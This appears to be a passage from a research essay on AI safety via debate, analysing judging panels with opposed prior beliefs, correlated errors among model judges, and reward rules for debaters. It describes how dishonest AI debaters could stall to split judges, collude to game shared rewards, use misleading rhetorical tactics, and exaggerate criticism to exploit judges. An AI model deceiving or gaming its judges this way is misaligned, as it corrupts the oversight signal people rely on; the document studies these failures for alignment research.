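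Carro and colleagues also tried to create beliefs by changing a model's internal activity instead of its instructions. In the three small open models, they identified a direction of activity corresponding to a type of person, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, and kept activity along that direction from falling below a set level. Used alone, this method produced answers that matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt. It also damaged Gemma's knowledge. Even when the method was meant to give Gemma a correct belief, Gemma's accuracy before the debate was 61.5%, compared with 72.3% for the unaltered model.

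Another approach is to find out what a model already believes, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* for four models that served as debaters. They asked each model 300 moral and opinion questions five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But if they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that the judge described to them would favour.

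The judge in that study was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and wasn't assigned a belief. The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs, and the questions had no right answers, so the results can't show whether prior beliefs made its verdicts less accurate. Researchers could use the same test to sort model judges into camps by the beliefs they already have, but it is hard to find enough factual questions on which capable models firmly disagree. Fine-tuning some judges on texts written as if a false belief were true might create such disagreement, and researchers could then use the rewording test to check whether those judges had adopted the belief.

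## Applying a cross-camp rule to debate verdicts

No published study appears to have used cross-camp agreement to decide AI debates, but existing experiments show how to set up a judging panel for this and roughly how often it would reach a verdict.

The organizers find out what each judge believes, either with a screening survey, as Rahman and colleagues did, or with questions just before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. They then assign each debate to one judge from each camp. They don't tell the debaters what the judges believe, because debaters who knew could tailor their arguments to those beliefs.

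The two judges read the debate separately and answer without discussing it or seeing each other's verdict. The organizers then apply the concurrence rule to the two answers.

With model judges, the organizers should also vary the order of the arguments. The small open model Llama was right about twice as often when the correct side came first (83.3% vs. 42.4%). Assuming their errors are otherwise independent, two Llama judges who read the same order would agree in 62% of cases and be right in 71% of those, because the bias pushes both towards the same answer. If they read opposite orders, they would agree in only 45% of cases but be right in 79% of those. This method treats reading order as if it were a prior. The method doesn't work for Gemma, whose accuracies in the two orders add up to less than 100%.

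### Asking judges or inferring their camps

A debate organizer could also try to infer camps from past verdicts, as Community Notes does from past ratings. This requires judges to have decided many of the same cases. In the Birdwatch data of Wojcik and colleagues, 7,544 raters gave about 160,700 ratings, an average of about 21 each, but the median note had only 4 ratings before filtering.

Debate experiments have much less data, with panels of one to seven judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each human participant judged a single debate, so there were no earlier verdicts to compare. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges averaged 8.8 debates each, and each claim was debated 3.7 times on average. Both averages are below the Birdwatch minimums of 10 ratings per rater and 5 per note.

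Model judges can easily judge thousands of debates, so it is feasible to infer their camps from their verdicts. But the inferred factor would represent whatever divides the verdicts most, which could be a preference for long arguments rather than a belief about the subject. Measuring each judge's belief about the subject before the debate avoids this ambiguity.

Measured priors can still be imprecise. About a third of people's first answers to the specific questions went against their general beliefs. Organizers can avoid this mismatch by pairing judges whose first answers differ. But stating an answer might make a judge reluctant to change it. Both studies asked every judge for a first answer, so they can't show whether this happens.

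### How many debates a panel would decide

The formula for two opposed judges estimates coverage and precision from the accuracies that Carro and colleagues published for judges with correct and erroneous general beliefs. The last three columns below are calculated from those accuracies and are not results of the study. The coverage and precision figures assume that the two judges' errors are independent.

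| Judges and protocol | Accuracy with correct / erroneous belief | Cases decided | Right when decided | Right minus wrong verdicts per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 70.2% / 44.1% | 48% | 65% | +14 |
| Humans, consultancy | 58.3% / 34.4% | 47% | 42% | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 93.4% / 8.1% | 14% | 56% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 75% / 21% | 36% | 44% | −4 |
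| GPT-5.2, debate | 99.5% / 5.6% | 6% | 92% | +5 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 94.9% / 26.8% | 29% | 87% | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 100% / 20.2% | 20% | 100% | +20 |

A human panel would decide about half the debates and get 65% of those right, compared with 57% for a single judge drawn equally often from either camp. Before the debate, two opposed judges who agreed would have been right only about 42% of the time, so their agreement was evidence against an answer and became evidence for it only after the debate.

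Two Claude judges with opposing beliefs would decide few debates and be right on only slightly more than half of them. After a consultancy, they would decide more cases but be wrong more often than right. With roughly 200 verdicts per belief, neither result is clearly different from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score is also uncertain, because 198 correct answers out of 198 are compatible with a true error rate of 1.5%, which would lower the precision to about 94%.

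The last column doesn't depend on independence. If $c$ and $w$ are the two judges' accuracies, $c + w$ is the average number of right answers per pair. A pair has two right answers if both judges are right, one if they split and none if both are wrong. Subtracting 1 therefore gives

$$P(\text{both right}) - P(\text{both wrong}) = c + w - 1$$

however the errors are related. Positively correlated errors add the same amount to both probabilities. Coverage then rises and precision moves towards one half, without crossing it. For the human judges in the table, precision could fall from 65% to 60% at worst. Equivalently,

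$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c + w - 1}{2 \times \text{coverage}}$$

so anyone who knows the two accuracies and how often the judges agree can calculate precision without assuming independence.

The estimate is more favourable for the Covid-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues tested, because judges in both camps were right about 70% of the time after a debate. If their errors were independent, two judges, one from each camp, would agree on 58% of the claims and be right on 85% of those. But on many of these claims, both judges would have started with the right answer, so the panel would often only confirm what they already thought.

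Pairing judges by their first answers leaves only cases where they start out disagreeing. The rates at which judges kept right answers and corrected wrong ones suggest that such pairs would decide 46% of the Covid-19 cases with 82% precision, and 40% of the cases in the study by Carro and colleagues with 74% precision. Both estimates are rough because judges who start out right probably saw easier questions on average than judges who start out wrong.

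In consultancy, judges hear only one side, so their verdicts can be far from independent even when their first answers differ. Suppose two judges with different first answers hear the same consultant. Based on the switching rates that Rahman and colleagues report, they would agree in 70% of cases when the consultant is right, and 96% of those joint verdicts would be correct. When the consultant is wrong, they would still agree in 50% of cases, but only 18% of those joint verdicts would be correct.

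Both groups have released their data, so researchers could replace many of these estimates with counts. Each commercial model judged about 200 debates twice, once with the correct belief and once with the erroneous one. Matching the verdicts by debate would give the true agreement rate for every model and every pair of models, without new experiments.

There is less human data. If each of the 72 voting groups in the study by Carro and colleagues supplied one opposed pair, there would be about 34 joint verdicts, and an observed precision of 65% would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 730 pairs. Judges in the Covid-19 data can also be matched by claim, but they questioned the debaters and so read different transcripts. Comparing their verdicts would therefore not detect errors that a single misleading transcript causes in both judges.

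### A direct count from two models

One experiment already allows such a count. For the rooms that combined a person with two models assigned opposite beliefs, Carro and colleagues report each model's accuracy and how often the two models agreed. These percentages are consistent with 86 pairs of verdicts. The accuracy and agreement figures then give the number of joint verdicts that were right.

| When the models answered | Pairs that agreed | Joint verdicts that were right |
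|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 31 of 86 | 18 (58%) |
| After the debate | 29 of 86 | 28 (97%) |
| After discussing it | 29 of 86 | 20 (69%) |

After the debate, the models agreed about as often as before, but their joint verdicts were almost always right. Discussion between the models undid most of this improvement without making them agree more often, which is a reason to record the verdicts before the judges talk to each other.

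With only 29 joint verdicts, the true precision after the debate could be as low as about 82%. The result is also weak evidence on whether the two models err independently, because the model with the correct belief made only one mistake in 86 cases, leaving almost no opportunity for both to err together. Before the debate and after the discussion, when that model made more mistakes, the pairs agreed slightly more often than independent judges would have, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

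These pairs did far better than the estimate for two Claude judges. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a demographic profile as well as a belief. The judge with the erroneous belief reached the right answer 32.6% of the time instead of 8.1%. The experiment doesn't show whether the different models or the profiles caused the improvement.

### Shared errors among model judges

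Studies that use language models to judge other models' answers find that the judges' errors are strongly correlated. These judges had no opposing beliefs, so the results indicate what models have in common apart from any belief a prompt might give them.

Kohli measured an average error correlation of 0.391 between nine models, ranging from 0.161 to 0.603 for individual pairs. A standard formula converts an average correlation $\rho$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

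$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For these nine judges, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models labelled two sentences as contradictory when the human annotators didn't, which suggests that the models share a bias towards that label.

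Copies of one model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of at least 0.944 for Qwen3 models, which makes five copies equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent judges. One copy of the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, a jury of three copies 47.5%, and a jury of five 48.2%. For MiniMax models the correlation was between 0.664 and 0.706, so five copies would be equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4 independent judges.

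Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models are equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. On one dataset, errors were clearly more correlated within families than between them, but the ten models were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent judges.

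*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from its five best small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. The judges were also given the reference answer, so their task was easier than judging a debate.

The same dependence can mislead researchers who compare debate protocols. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons, a test that counted every judge's vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that counted each comparison once found one in 52%. If seven model judges read the same debate, a careful analysis would likewise treat it as one case rather than seven.

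Opposed beliefs should make the judges' errors less correlated, but they don't remove weaknesses the models share. An organizer could measure how often each pair of candidate judges errs together on debates with known answers, then choose the pairs whose errors are least correlated. This would help on new debates only if the judges' weaknesses stayed the same.

### Why personas are a poor substitute for opposed judges

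The easiest way to create two camps of model judges is to give copies of one model different instructions. But the concurrence rule works only if judges are more likely to abandon a prior when the prior is wrong than when it is right.

Small open models with assigned beliefs can fail this test. After a debate, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct assigned belief 25.9% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 13.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, two Qwen judges with opposite beliefs would agree in 32% of cases, and 69% of their joint verdicts would be wrong. Part of the reason is that both judges tend to favour the argument they read first. Claude Sonnet 4 barely passes. It corrected wrong beliefs 8.1% of the time and gave up correct ones 6.6% of the time, so its votes against an assigned belief are almost no evidence. GPT-4o does much better, correcting wrong beliefs 26.8% of the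 time and giving up correct ones 5.1% of the time.

An assigned belief also replaces knowledge the model already has. With no assigned belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of these questions after a debate and got 91.3% right. Two copies with opposite beliefs would probably be more accurate on the cases they decided, but they would leave 80% undecided, mostly because the prompt made them disagree. The unaltered model gets many of those undecided cases right.

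Milder personas may have the opposite problem of barely changing the verdicts. Laddha and colleagues gave judges six personas, including strict, lenient and safety-minded ones. Across the six, accuracy varied by 0.08 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 0.55 for Phi-4. With differences this small, a judge probably makes most of the same mistakes under every persona, although similar accuracy doesn't prove it. If so, agreement between a "strict" and a "lenient" copy adds little evidence beyond the verdict of one copy.

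The lenient persona did affect weaker judges. It reduced the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it led the model to accept wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. A lenient judge has a different threshold for calling an answer correct, not a different belief about the subject. Adding a demographic persona to an assigned belief made little difference in the small open models tested by Carro and colleagues. First answers matched the assigned belief 76.3% of the time without the persona and 77.9% with it.

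### What to do with undecided cases

A human panel would leave about half the debates undecided, and most of the model panels in the table would leave at least 70% undecided. The simplest response is to keep asking new opposed pairs until one agrees. If all questions were equally hard and errors were independent, this would decide every case with the same 65% precision as a single human pair that agrees. It would take an average of 2.1 pairs, or about four judges. Four judges voting once, two from each camp with ties decided by a coin, would be right only 61% of the time. Stopping as soon as a pair agrees is more efficient because, when the camps are equally reliable, splits along belief lines don't indicate which answer is right.

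Real questions differ in difficulty, and those that remain undecided are probably the ones where belief matters most. Later verdicts may therefore deserve less trust than earlier ones, so the organizers should record how many pairs each verdict took. With Claude judges, the procedure would use an average of 15 judges per case and still be right only 56% of the time. New copies of the same model would also tend to repeat the old verdicts, so in practice many cases might never be decided.

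Having the original judges discuss the case until they agree is a worse option. Panels of three Claude judges that had to agree did so in 96% of cases, but their accuracy fell. Requiring agreement can therefore leave few cases undecided without making the verdicts more accurate.

A new debate gives the judges new evidence, which could help if the first transcript was confusing or left out an important fact. Another pair of judges would read the same flawed text. The organizers could also have the debaters argue about the belief that divides the judges. If a doubter and a believer disagree about the crash in 2000, the next debate could be about whether supersonic airliners ever carried paying passengers.

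Results from people who read a debate on one question and answered another on the same topic give some indirect support for this idea. A pair of them with opposing beliefs would decide 49% of cases with 69% precision, about the same as after a debate on the question itself. None of them read two debates, so the experiment doesn't show how much a second debate adds. For Claude, a debate on a related question increased the gap between the two assigned beliefs, which would leave even more cases undecided.

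Expert review is the most reliable option where experts can determine the answer. Suppose experts are right 95% of the time and review every case on which two human judges disagree. They would review 52 of every 100 cases, and overall accuracy would be 81%. If they instead reviewed 52 cases chosen at random and single judges decided the rest, accuracy would be 77%. The concurrence rule therefore makes the experts' time somewhat more valuable.

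However, a confidence filter would improve on random review by about as much as the concurrence rule does, with only one judge per case. If experts reviewed every case in the study by Carro and colleagues on which a human judge's confidence was below 85, overall accuracy would be about 4 percentage points higher than if they reviewed the same number of randomly chosen cases. The filter would require more expert reviews than the concurrence rule, 72 per 100 cases instead of 52. Organizers could also combine the two methods by sending a case to an expert if the judges disagree or if either is unsure.

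Experts should review some of the cases on which the judges agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would never reveal an error the judges share.

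## What debaters would be rewarded for

The concurrence rule can filter verdicts or set the debaters' reward. As a filter, it determines which verdicts to trust after the judges have voted, and withholding a verdict doesn't affect later debates. When the rule sets the reward in training, every debate needs a score, even if the judges split, and the debaters learn to argue in whatever way scores well.

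### Agreement as a reward

A vote for a debater's answer counts as +1 and a vote against it as −1. The simplest way to turn the concurrence rule into a reward is to give the debater +1 if both judges accept its answer, −1 if both reject it and 0 if they split.

| Congenial judge | Opposed judge | Concurrence reward | Average of the two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
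| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns are identical, so requiring agreement doesn't change a debater's average reward. It is the same as the average reward from a single judge who is equally likely to be drawn from either camp. This is true even if the judges' errors are correlated.

If the two judges accept an answer with probabilities $a$ and $b$, its expected reward is $a + b - 1$. For a true answer this equals $c + w - 1$, which is positive when $c + w$ exceeds 1, the same condition under which agreement is informative. With the accuracies that Carro and colleagues measured after a debate, a truthful debater would receive an average reward of 0.14 from two human judges with opposing beliefs, but only 0.02 from two Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned opposite beliefs.

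A second judge makes the reward less noisy. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, a true answer earns 0.5 on average either way, but the variance falls from 0.75 with one randomly drawn judge to 0.33 with an opposed pair whose errors are independent. Training could reach the same result with fewer debates.

The protection against priors comes from balancing the panel. If a share $s$ of the judges belongs to the camp that favours the true answer, that answer's expected reward is

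$$(c + w - 1) + (2s - 1)(c - w)$$

The second term is the effect of belief, and it is zero when $s$ is one half. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.3, a balanced panel gives a truthful debater an average reward of 0.2. If only a fifth of the judges favour the true answer, the average reward falls to 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.16, and the debater would get a higher reward by defending the false one. Training with such a panel would teach debaters to work out what most judges already believe.

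Kenton and colleagues give the solver its share of the eight judge votes and the critic the rest. They could balance their panel by drawing four votes from each camp.

Taking a majority vote within each camp first could remove the reward signal. With $c$ = 0.9, $w$ = 0.3 and large camps, the two majorities always disagree, so every debate scores 0. Averaging the individual votes still gives the truthful debater a score of 0.2.

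Balance also fails to cancel the effect of judges' beliefs when one camp is more stubborn than the other. In the earlier example of such camps ($c$ = 1 and $w$ = 0.1 against $c$ = 0.7 and $w$ = 0.6), a truthful debater's expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.2 when the truth is uncongenial to the stubborn camp, and 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6 when it is congenial. The debaters would learn to defend the stubborn camp's answer whether or not it is true.

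Many training methods reinforce behaviour that scores above the debater's recent average and discourage behaviour that scores below it. Under these methods, discarding a split debate has the same effect as giving it an average score. A debater that usually wins would therefore have less reason to avoid splits if they were discarded than if they scored 0. If the debater's average is zero, the two options are equivalent.

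### Paying only for joint acceptance

A stricter rule does make agreement matter by giving a debater a reward of 1 if both camps accept its answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sympathetic judge accepts the answer with probability 0.9 and the opposed judge with probability 0.4. If their votes are independent, the debater's average reward is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

Suppose a debater has a 90% chance of persuading a sympathetic judge and a 40% chance of persuading an opposed one, and is rewarded only if both vote in the debater's favour. If the votes are independent, the chance of a reward is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Ten more percentage points with the opposed judge would raise it to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, a gain of 0.09, while ten more with the sympathetic judge would raise it to 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40, a gain of 0.04. The debater therefore gains more than twice as much from the same improvement with the opposed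 judge. If the reward were instead the share of votes in the debater's favour, either improvement would add 0.05.

It also discourages arguments that please one camp at the other's expense. A partisan argument might raise acceptance from 90% to 98% in one camp and lower it from 40% to 35% in the other. The average would rise from 65% to 66.5%, but the chance that both judges accept would fall from 36% to 34.3%.

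However, the strict rule gives a debater no more reason than averaging does to choose the true answer. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, the true answer earns 0.54 and the false one 0.04 under the strict rule, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under averaging. The difference is 0.5 under both rules, and in general it is $c + w - 1$. The strict rule mainly changes which judge a debater tries hardest to persuade.

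The strict rule, which rewards a debater only when judges from both camps accept the answer, penalises true but unwelcome answers. If one camp accepts such an answer 90% of the time and the opposed camp only 10%, a debater who defends it earns nothing in 91% of debates. A debater free to word its own answer could earn more by being vague. A vague answer that each camp accepts 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 under the strict rule, while a clear answer that one camp accepts 90% of the time and the other 40% earns 0.36. Averaging the verdicts also favours the vague answer, but only by 0.70 to 0.65.

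Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a reason to accept some of this drawback. They tested how well weaker models could judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right answers that it rejected. The researchers argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. They did not train a model on these verdicts.

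In the two-judge model, requiring both judges to accept an answer reduces the share of wrong answers rewarded from 25% to 4%, and the share of right answers rewarded from 75% to 54%. That may be a good trade by Elasky and colleagues' argument, but the argument is stronger when rejections are random than when they are caused by judges' beliefs. If one camp keeps rejecting the true answers on its least favourite subject, training makes those answers less likely relative to answers that do earn a reward, so the model learns to avoid truths the camp dislikes.

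### What the other side gains from a split

The strict rule also has to specify what the opponent earns. If the opponent gets whatever the defender doesn't, it wins whenever the judges split. It then needs only one judge on its side, and it already has the one who disagrees with the defender.

A debater can split the judges by stalling. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse debates as games and show how a dishonest debater can raise a plausible objection that takes several statements to answer. A judge with limited patience may decide before the honest debater has finished. In their model of independent evidence, each argument multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so the judge's prior gives one side a head start.

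Suppose a believer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the supersonic crash involved a commercial flight, and a doubter starts with odds of 4 to 1 against. If the honest debater's full case multiplies the odds by 6, the believer ends at 24 to 1 and the doubter at 1.5 to 1, so both accept the true answer. If the dishonest debater's stalling reduces the factor to 3, they end at 12 to 1 and 0.75 to 1, and the panel splits. Stalling therefore raises the dishonest debater's score from −1 to 0 under the concurrence reward, and from a complete loss to a complete win under the strict rule.

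An alternative is to reward each debater only when both judges accept that debater's answer, so that neither is rewarded for a split. The table shows what each side gains by shifting one judge's acceptance rate for the defender's answer by 10 percentage points in its own favour. It uses the earlier acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.4, with votes scored 1 or 0 under averaging.

| Reward rule | Defender, congenial judge | Defender, opposed judge | Opponent, congenial judge | Opponent, opposed judge |
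|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the votes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Defender needs both votes, opponent gets the rest | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Each side needs both votes for its own answer | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

If the opponent receives whatever reward the defender doesn't, it gains most by strengthening the belief of the judge who already disagrees with the defender's answer. If each side needs both judges' votes, the opponent gains most by persuading the judge who favours the defender's answer. Each debater then concentrates on the judge who leans against it, which is what a bridging rule is meant to encourage.

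But this version is no longer zero-sum, and Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters may then cooperate at the expense of accuracy. One of their examples is a rule that penalises both debaters when a debate is inconclusive. Rewarding neither side when the judges split creates a similar incentive. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, debaters who competed honestly would get a joint verdict in 58% of debates, so each would earn 0.29 on average if they were equally likely to defend the truth. If they took turns losing on purpose and the judges always chose the intended winner, each could earn 0.5. The judges would agree more often, but their agreement would not be evidence of which answer was true.

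Kenton and colleagues likewise say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try their hardest to win. They start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and train them in a way meant to keep them from learning to collude. Their solver and critic are the same model in two roles, so a shared reward might make cooperation easier to learn. Averaging the votes of a balanced panel avoids this problem because one debater's gain is always the other's loss.

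### Appeals that work on both camps

An appeal to one camp's beliefs often loses votes in the other, so a balanced panel gives a debater little reason to use it. An appeal that works on everyone is rewarded more. In the example with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.4, raising both rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.10 to the reward under averaging and 0.14 under the strict rule. The reward is the same whether the appeal is good evidence or a misleading use of language.

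Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested misleading appeals on people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a rhetorical tactic: making its case longer, using technical-sounding language, relying on logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge on information presented early. The side using the tactic was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of the truth.

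Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a bonus for identifying the culprit. The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). Estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the tactics worked as a group, but it can't show which ones did.

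The researchers didn't measure participants' prior beliefs. They left out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. Participants are unlikely to have had firm beliefs about the suspects in a fictional case, so the tactics probably didn't depend on appealing to existing beliefs. But the study can't show whether the tactics would sway two judges with opposing beliefs equally.

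A rough comparison suggests that an effect of this size could erase a truthful debater's advantage. If votes count as +1 or −1, an 8.6-point shift in the vote changes the reward by 0.17. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study would give a truthful debater an expected reward of only 0.14. If the tactics worked as well on those judges and only the dishonest debater used them, that reward would fall to about −0.03. The two studies used different questions and participants, so the true figure could be positive or negative.

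In training, the truthful debater could learn the same tactics. If the tactics helped both sides equally, they would cancel out and the truth would keep its advantage. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used a tactic. They also told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them. On the other hand, their method of selecting manipulated debates was mild compared with training. They kept a debate if at least one of six model judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, whereas a debater in training would adapt to its judges over many debates.

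Some participants may have recognized the tactics and discounted them. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side manipulative once they have voted against it. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Asking judges to check the evidence for each claim might help, though the participants who focused on evidence unprompted may have been better judges to begin with.

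Speaking order may also have caused shared errors. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases. Each story had a fixed order, so part of this preference may reflect which suspects came first. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for order effects by reversing the order. If the debaters' rewards change greatly, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well.

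### Which errors training amplifies

According to UK AISI, a protocol can overcome random errors in human judgment by collecting enough judgments, but it must also be robust to systematic errors. If an appeal misleads most judges in both camps, a larger panel only rewards the debater more reliably for using it.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. It argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce this risk, but that juries whose members share a bias would not. It also argues that it is crucial to test protocols on the worst-case claims a debater could steer towards, rather than on average. Carro and colleagues' own experiments measure only average performance, because their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements.

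The difference between average and worst-case performance can be large. With $c$ = 0.9 and $w$ = 0.6, two opposed judges both accept a false answer in 4% of debates. Suppose a debater can support a false answer with any of 50 arguments, and each has an independent 4% chance of being one that reliably fools both judges. The chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰ = 87%. Untrained debaters would rarely use such an argument, but a debater that found one in training would keep using it, and the 93% precision calculated for the filter would no longer apply.

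In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, both the solver and the critic learned to cause errors of this kind. Without the critic, the solver's peak accuracy was below the 77.3% it reached when the reward came from the correct answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap. The solver learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

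Kenton and colleagues report that the critic pointed out real mistakes but also used emphatic formatting and exaggerated how serious the mistakes were. The word limit kept the critic from winning through length, but it may also leave too little space to explain a subtle flaw. The researchers mention a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose but the critic persuaded the judge with spurious criticism.

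The critic's tactics didn't depend on what the judge believed about the mathematics, so splitting the eight votes between copies with opposite assigned beliefs probably wouldn't have stopped them. Both sets of copies would still favour long or emphatic criticism. The word limit worked because it directly prevented long criticism, but someone had to notice the problem first. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it.

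Using different kinds of judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a judge called Jev with several large language models. There were 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong and all the stronger language models had also given a verdict. In 82 of those cases, the median verdict of three of the stronger models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference answers may be wrong, which would make shared errors look more common than they are. But if most are right, a debater that learned to cause these errors in one judge would often fool the others too.

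Judges who trust a critic too readily can also increase the reward for its tactics. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead. If judges in both camps did this, training would reward a critic for sounding sure of its objections, whether or not they were correct.

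Irving and colleagues suggest that if people judge debates better on some questions than on others, it may be enough to know which questions they can't judge confidently. They also cite research in which people scored better on science tests when told to focus on knowledge rather than belief. Organizers could try such instructions and measure $c$ and $w$ on questions with known answers, then train debaters only on the kinds of questions where the truth has a clear advantage. They would have to keep measuring during training, because $c$ and $w$ depend on the arguments the judges hear, and the dishonest side is rewarded for finding arguments that lower them.
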